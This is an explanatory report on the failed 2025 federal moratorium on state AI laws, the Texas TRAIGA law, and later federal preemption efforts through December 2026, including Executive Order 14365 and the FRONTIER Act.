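- Arkansas had set basic copyright rules for generative AI, protected people against the use of their likeness without consent, and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people.
- Utah requires disclosure when someone is interacting with AI.

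Tutor added laws that few people would think of as AI regulation, such as age checks on adult websites and a New York law requiring parental consent before minors see addictive feeds. She argued that the term "automated decision system" was broad enough to include the algorithms behind nearly every online platform. The Senate had kept the House's definition, and a feed that recommends videos could plausibly fall under it. An age check fits the definition less easily, unless it uses software to estimate someone's age.

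### The constitutional objection

The legislators also said the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people any powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. This is weak as a general objection, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce and companies sell AI across state lines. The moratorium's supporters made this reply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press account.

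The objection is stronger against the House version if it rests on the anti-commandeering principle. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. It held that Congress may preempt state law only by regulating private parties, not by giving orders to states. The House version addressed states and set no rules for companies. Its defenders could have answered that it gave companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, much as federal law frees airlines from state control of their fares. A court might well have accepted that argument, but the drafting made it harder to make than it needed to be.

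The Senate version avoided most of this problem because states could refuse the money. Congress may attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, related to the purpose of the spending, and not so heavy that states have no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it held that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid funds, more than a tenth of a typical state budget, to make the state expand the program.

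Withholding a share of a new $500 million fund is much closer to the highway case. Taking back existing broadband grants would look more like the Medicaid case, although the sums are a far smaller share of state budgets. A state's best argument would probably have been that the condition was unclear, because senators could not agree on how much money a state could lose.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

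Four Republican senators had openly opposed the moratorium: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. The Texas Tribune reported that most of the 47 Democrats also wanted it removed. If all 47 voted to strike it, the four Republicans would give them a bare majority of 51, so winning over even one of the four mattered a great deal to Cruz.

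Cruz reached a deal with Blackburn over the weekend of 28 and 29 June. The deal cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the link to the $500 million. It also exempted "generally applicable" laws and gave examples, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last example was meant to cover the ELVIS Act. But the exemption covered such laws only if they dealt with AI without placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on it.

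The amendment improved on the House version by joining its conditions with "or" instead of "and", so an ordinary fraud law would no longer have needed to promote AI to be exempt. But it lacked the House version's exception for criminal penalties. Along with TRAIGA, Abbott had signed a bill making it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes. If Texas had taken the money, it would have had to argue that the deepfake law was generally applicable.

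Experts disagreed about the burden clause. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warned that it would cause more litigation without saving the laws Blackburn cared about. Reason reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the longer list of examples made those laws more likely to survive. The list probably did help, but whenever a state tried to enforce a law written to restrain AI, a company could still call the burden disproportionate because other products did not bear it. The Center for Democracy and Technology expected so many lawsuits that they would create a patchwork of their own, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

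The deal would have done little for Texas. TRAIGA names AI throughout, so its bans would have had trouble qualifying as generally applicable. The main gain would have been that Texas could enforce them from 2030 instead of 2035.

Blackburn withdrew late on Monday 30 June. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*, she said the provision could let Big Tech continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in proposing amendment 2814, which read in full, "Strike section 40012." That section contained both the pause and the $500 million, so removing it would also deny states the money.

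### The vote

Blackburn's amendment came up after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during a 27-hour session of back-to-back votes. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. He then withdrew the compromise. He suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, because many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 in record vote 363. Cruz and Cornyn voted to strike the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

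Not all of the 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium opposed preemption. Cruz, one of the 99, had led the campaign for the moratorium and plainly had not changed his mind. Once he had given up, a senator who agreed with him had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The compromise was also gone by then, so a vote to keep the section was a vote for the ten-year version. Tillis opposed the budget bill as a whole, so his lone vote to keep the moratorium is hard to read as a sign of special enthusiasm for it.

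Several leading opponents wanted federal rules of some kind. Blackburn said states should be free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. Cantwell called for a national framework. Angela Paxton told the Associated Press that she favored limited federal legislation on national security and interstate commerce, leaving the rest to the states. Guthrie, whose committee had produced the House version, said he still hoped for "state preemption in the end".

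Nobody knows how a vote on the compromise would have gone. Cruz had an obvious interest in saying that it would have passed. But *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked capable of surviving only hours before the vote.

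### Why the moratorium failed

Cruz blamed "outside interests". On the Senate floor he listed China, Governor Newsom, the head of a teachers' union and "radical leftwing groups", among others. Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators. Democrats and unions had opposed the moratorium all along, so their opposition is unlikely to explain why a Republican senator accepted a deal on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday.

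Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) gives more weight to Cruz's tactics. Tying the moratorium to BEAD satisfied the Byrd rule, but it let opponents warn every state that its share of $42 billion was at risk. When Blackburn made her deal, advocacy groups attacked the burden clause as a loophole that would strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists. The BEAD dispute helps explain why the opposition spread so widely, especially in rural states, but the attack on the burden clause better fits the timing of Blackburn's reversal.

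Adam Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, thought conservative hostility to Big Tech was the decisive factor. The right did organize against the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, appeared on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators to oppose an "AI amnesty". He also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements for conservative audiences repeating old warnings about AI from conservatives, including Cruz himself. But this hostility was several years old and had not stopped the House from passing the moratorium in May. It probably would not have had an effect without a senator in Blackburn's position.

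Blackburn told the Senate that she regretted not finding a compromise that protected governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had raised concerns. Tennessee officials had been raising the issue for weeks. The state's attorney general joined Blackburn and Cantwell at a public discussion on 18 June, Governor Bill Lee signed the letter of 27 June, and Bo Watson, a state senator who had worked on the ELVIS Act, spoke at the press conference. They probably mattered, though their influence is hard to separate from that of the advocacy groups, which were making the same argument about the same law.

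The House was another difficulty for Cruz. It had passed the budget bill by one vote in May and would have to vote again on the Senate's text. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said she would oppose the bill if it still contained the moratorium. Republican leaders could hardly risk Trump's main legislative project for a provision that divided their party. The House approved the final version on 3 July by 218 to 214, so two more Republican defections would have defeated it. Trump signed it the next day.

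Texas officials had less visible influence than those in Tennessee. Capriglione and Angela Paxton had taken their objections to the offices of both Texas senators, but Cruz kept defending the compromise until Blackburn abandoned it. Cornyn, despite his concern about TRAIGA, voted to strike the moratorium only after Cruz had conceded.

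## Later attempts to override state AI laws and the Texas response (July 2025 to December 2026)

On the day of the 99–1 vote, Capriglione told Privacy Daily that everybody could now see that creating a federal model for AI would be "close to impossible." He expected Ken Paxton to enforce TRAIGA as actively as the state's privacy law. Capriglione's multistate working group, which had continued after the Future of Privacy Forum stopped supporting it, planned to meet the next day. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat in the group, said the moratorium had brought legislators from the two parties closer together.

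Capriglione has been right about Congress so far, since it had still not passed a national AI law by early December 2026. But the campaign against state laws resumed within weeks of the moratorium's defeat. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposed taking broadband money from states whose AI laws it found too "burdensome".

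### The defense bill and the Texas senators' letter

On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense bill, to which members of Congress often attach unrelated measures. Trump endorsed the plan the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". A defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed Democratic support. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the proposal a poison pill.

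Angela Paxton and 15 other Texas state senators wrote to Cruz and Cornyn on 24 November, asking them to defend TRAIGA and oppose any federal limit on state AI rules. The 16 senators, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, made up just over half of the 31-seat chamber, which had passed TRAIGA unanimously.

In the letter, the senators repeated Paxton's June warning that a moratorium would make the state's protections "moot". House leaders had not released their text when Quinlan reported the plan, so the warning assumed a ban as broad as the summer's. The senators also raised the prospect of artificial general intelligence and of cyberattacks by foreign adversaries. They argued that states could respond faster than Washington and "must not be handcuffed during a crisis", as FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported. That argument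 is weaker for Texas than for most states because its legislature holds a regular session only every other year, although the attorney general can act at any time if he has a law to enforce.

Republicans left preemption out of the defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Some had pushed for a compromise that would let states keep laws against fraud and laws protecting children.

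### Texas conservatives who wanted federal rules

George P. Bush, the Texas land commissioner from 2015 to 2023, supported Cruz's moratorium in the Star-Telegram article *To beat China on AI, we must block mishmash of state rules*. He wrote it in early July 2025, the week the Senate passed the budget bill and months before the November letter. Bush said he believed deeply in states' rights but considered AI an exception because it matters to national security and crosses state lines. He argued that states should not act alone on AI, just as they do not set their own military strategy.

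The comparison with military strategy is weak because the Constitution gives the conduct of war to the federal government, while states have long policed fraud and the abuse of children. But Bush did want federal rules to protect against deepfakes, misuse of data and algorithmic discrimination, and the moratorium did not provide them.

Texas Policy Research, which had published the free-market letter against Capriglione's first draft, did not like the narrower HB 149 much better. It said in *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* that it had recommended opposing the bill unless legislators added strict limits, an expiry date and exemptions for small businesses. After Paxton's letter, it argued for a temporary federal pause, using TRAIGA as its "cautionary example", in *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws*.

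Its most specific complaint was about cost. The Legislative Budget Board, which estimates what Texas bills will cost, expected TRAIGA to cost the state $24.9 million over the 2026–27 budget period and $10.2 million a year after that, or about 33 cents a year for each Texan. The state would need 20 new employees, the attorney general would spend $4 million a year on outside experts, and the sandbox and related audits would cost another $3 million. Texans who think this is too much can ask the Legislature to cut it. A federal pause would be a poor way to save the money, since the sandbox would probably have survived even the House version of the moratorium.

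Texas Policy Research also said that TRAIGA imposed "heavy documentation requirements" on developers and deployers. The law requires no regular reports from private companies outside the sandbox. But Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) explains that once a consumer complains, the attorney general's demands can include "any other documents reasonably necessary" for the investigation. The criticism has some merit because a cautious small developer might well prepare those records in advance.

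TPPF and Texas Policy Research both wanted Congress to restrain state AI laws, but they disagreed about Texas's own law, HB 149. TPPF had celebrated it, while Texas Policy Research thought it showed how easily a state could end up imitating California and Colorado.

### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which was meant to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Cruz stood beside him and called AI a race whose winner would spread its values. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, goes through the order section by section. The main instructions were these:

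- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to review state AI laws and identify "onerous" ones. It had 90 days to publish the result.
- Commerce was also to make states with onerous laws ineligible for certain BEAD money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
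- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot itself void a state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives precedence only to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. Carol Alvarado, the Houston Democrat who leads her party's caucus in the Texas Senate, said that only Congress could preempt state law, according to Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws*, a republished Texas Tribune article. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) similarly advised companies that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened.

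The task force therefore has to win in court. LawAI expected it to argue that some state laws conflict with existing federal regulations and that others violate the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) quotes the order as saying that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

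A state law is not invalid just because it affects companies in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers affected were in other states. In Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called the order's plan "a hodgepodge" of faulty legal theories.

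A commerce clause challenge to TRAIGA would be especially weak, because the law treats Texas and out-of-state companies alike and a developer can comply nationwide by not setting out to cause the listed harms. A First Amendment challenge looks more promising, at least against the ban on AI that incites self-harm or crime, because that ban concerns what a chatbot says.

### The broadband money and the exception for children

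The order put less money at risk than Texas's $3.3 billion BEAD award, which FOX 4 and The Texas Tribune both cited alongside the funding threat. It barred states with onerous laws only from "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The review of other grants could eventually have put more at risk, but the order did not specify which grants or how much money.

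The condition also has a weaker legal basis than the one in the Senate version of the moratorium. Congress would have written the Senate's condition into the law that created the money. Months after the Senate voted to strike that condition, the administration was attaching a similar one to a program that Congress had funded in 2021.

The child-safety exception was narrower than some reports suggested. FOX 4 and The Texas Tribune described it as an exception to the whole order. In Arroyo's account, it applied only to the advisers' draft law, which was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or government procurement. It did not restrict the task force or the funding condition. The White House also said that it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026),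 an Associated Press report. TRAIGA's ban on sexual chatbots that imitate children was therefore probably safe, though the order's text did not guarantee it.

Paxton and other opponents feared that the order would discourage legislatures from acting, even with its exceptions. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted Texas to lead in AI but not "in AI generated child porn". On 26 December she wrote that Texas should not stop protecting children, consumers and infrastructure "before there is meaningful federal legislation". As in her summer comments, she did not rule out a federal law.

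Thirty-six attorneys general signed a letter opposing broad federal preemption. Ken Paxton, who is responsible for enforcing TRAIGA, did not sign and left the public defense of the law to others. His absence from the letter does not show that he favored preemption.

### TRAIGA in force

TRAIGA took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes Ken Paxton as an aggressive enforcer against AI companies and the first state attorney general to bring a consumer protection case specifically about AI. But the enforcement it describes uses the state's consumer protection and privacy laws, which do not depend on TRAIGA. It is unclear whether he has used the new law. A lack of lawsuits would be weak evidence that he has not, because a company that fixes a problem within the 60-day notice period never goes to court.

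As of mid-June 2026, the Associated Press had found no indication that the administration had followed through on its threats by suing over a state AI law or withholding money under the order. In February, supporters of AI regulation in Texas had told Roll Call that the state stood by its decision to go ahead.

It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department ever listed TRAIGA as onerous. The order names only Colorado's AI law, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, and ZwillGen expected the list to focus on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency requirements. Capriglione's first bill contained all three in some form, and by dropping most of these duties he had removed the most likely reasons for federal officials to object. The order also let Commerce name state laws that promote innovation, according to Morrison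 Foerster (2025), so the department could even have named TRAIGA as one of them.

Texas's biometric law, which TRAIGA amended, was more exposed. Its consent rule is similar to the one in Illinois's biometric privacy law, which S&P Global reported in March was among the most likely targets. But individuals can sue under the Illinois law, while only the attorney general can enforce the Texas one, so companies have had much more reason to complain about Illinois.

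An administration that chooses which states to sue can restrain California and spare Texas, much as TPPF had wanted in May 2025. Texas would then depend on the administration's goodwill, and a later president could choose to sue it.

### From preemption to a federal floor

States kept legislating in 2026. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. In Illinois, a bill requiring independent audits of advanced AI developers passed almost unanimously.

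The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March. The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws, along with federal legislation on children, intellectual property and free speech. Unlike the moratorium, the framework included some national rules in exchange for preemption.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Supporters of the moratorium had lacked such an estimate. Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate relies heavily on those assumptions because so few of the state laws passed in 2025 put specific duties on AI companies.

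On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* adds that the draft would not have preempted generally applicable laws either.

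Most of TRAIGA's bans cover both developing and deploying an AI system, and this draft would have treated the two differently. Texas could still have penalized a company that ran a chatbot designed to encourage suicide, but it might have lost a case against a company that only built and sold the chatbot. Texas could have argued that its bans concern finished AI systems and not the models inside them, but many developers make both.

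Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the existing floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet for the most advanced AI, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

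Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The larger of these developers would have to undergo yearly audits and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on use and deployment, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own agencies.

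On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, which sets a national minimum and lets more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

TRAIGA would lose almost nothing under either form of the clause. Its bans on discrimination, incitement and sexual deepfakes do not involve audits or incident reports, and the exceptions for minors and state agencies cover much of the rest. The one possible conflict is with the attorney general's power to demand information after a complaint. In the July text, quoted here from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the restricted subjects include a developer's disclosures "to any State, member of the public, or other person" about risk. A developer might have cited that to resist a Texas demand for its safety policies. The argument would have been weak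 where the complaint was about discrimination, which is not a catastrophic risk, and a federal floor should make it weaker still.

Texas could even gain enforcement power from the bill. The July version let state attorneys general opt in to receive safety reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, well above TRAIGA's penalties. The federal attorney general could intervene in these suits, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case.

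A federal floor would address complaints about a patchwork of state laws much less than overriding those laws would, because California could still set stricter rules that companies follow nationwide. That was Cruz's complaint from the start. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

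Any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), so Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. The Texas Legislature also returns in January, for its first regular session since passing TRAIGA.
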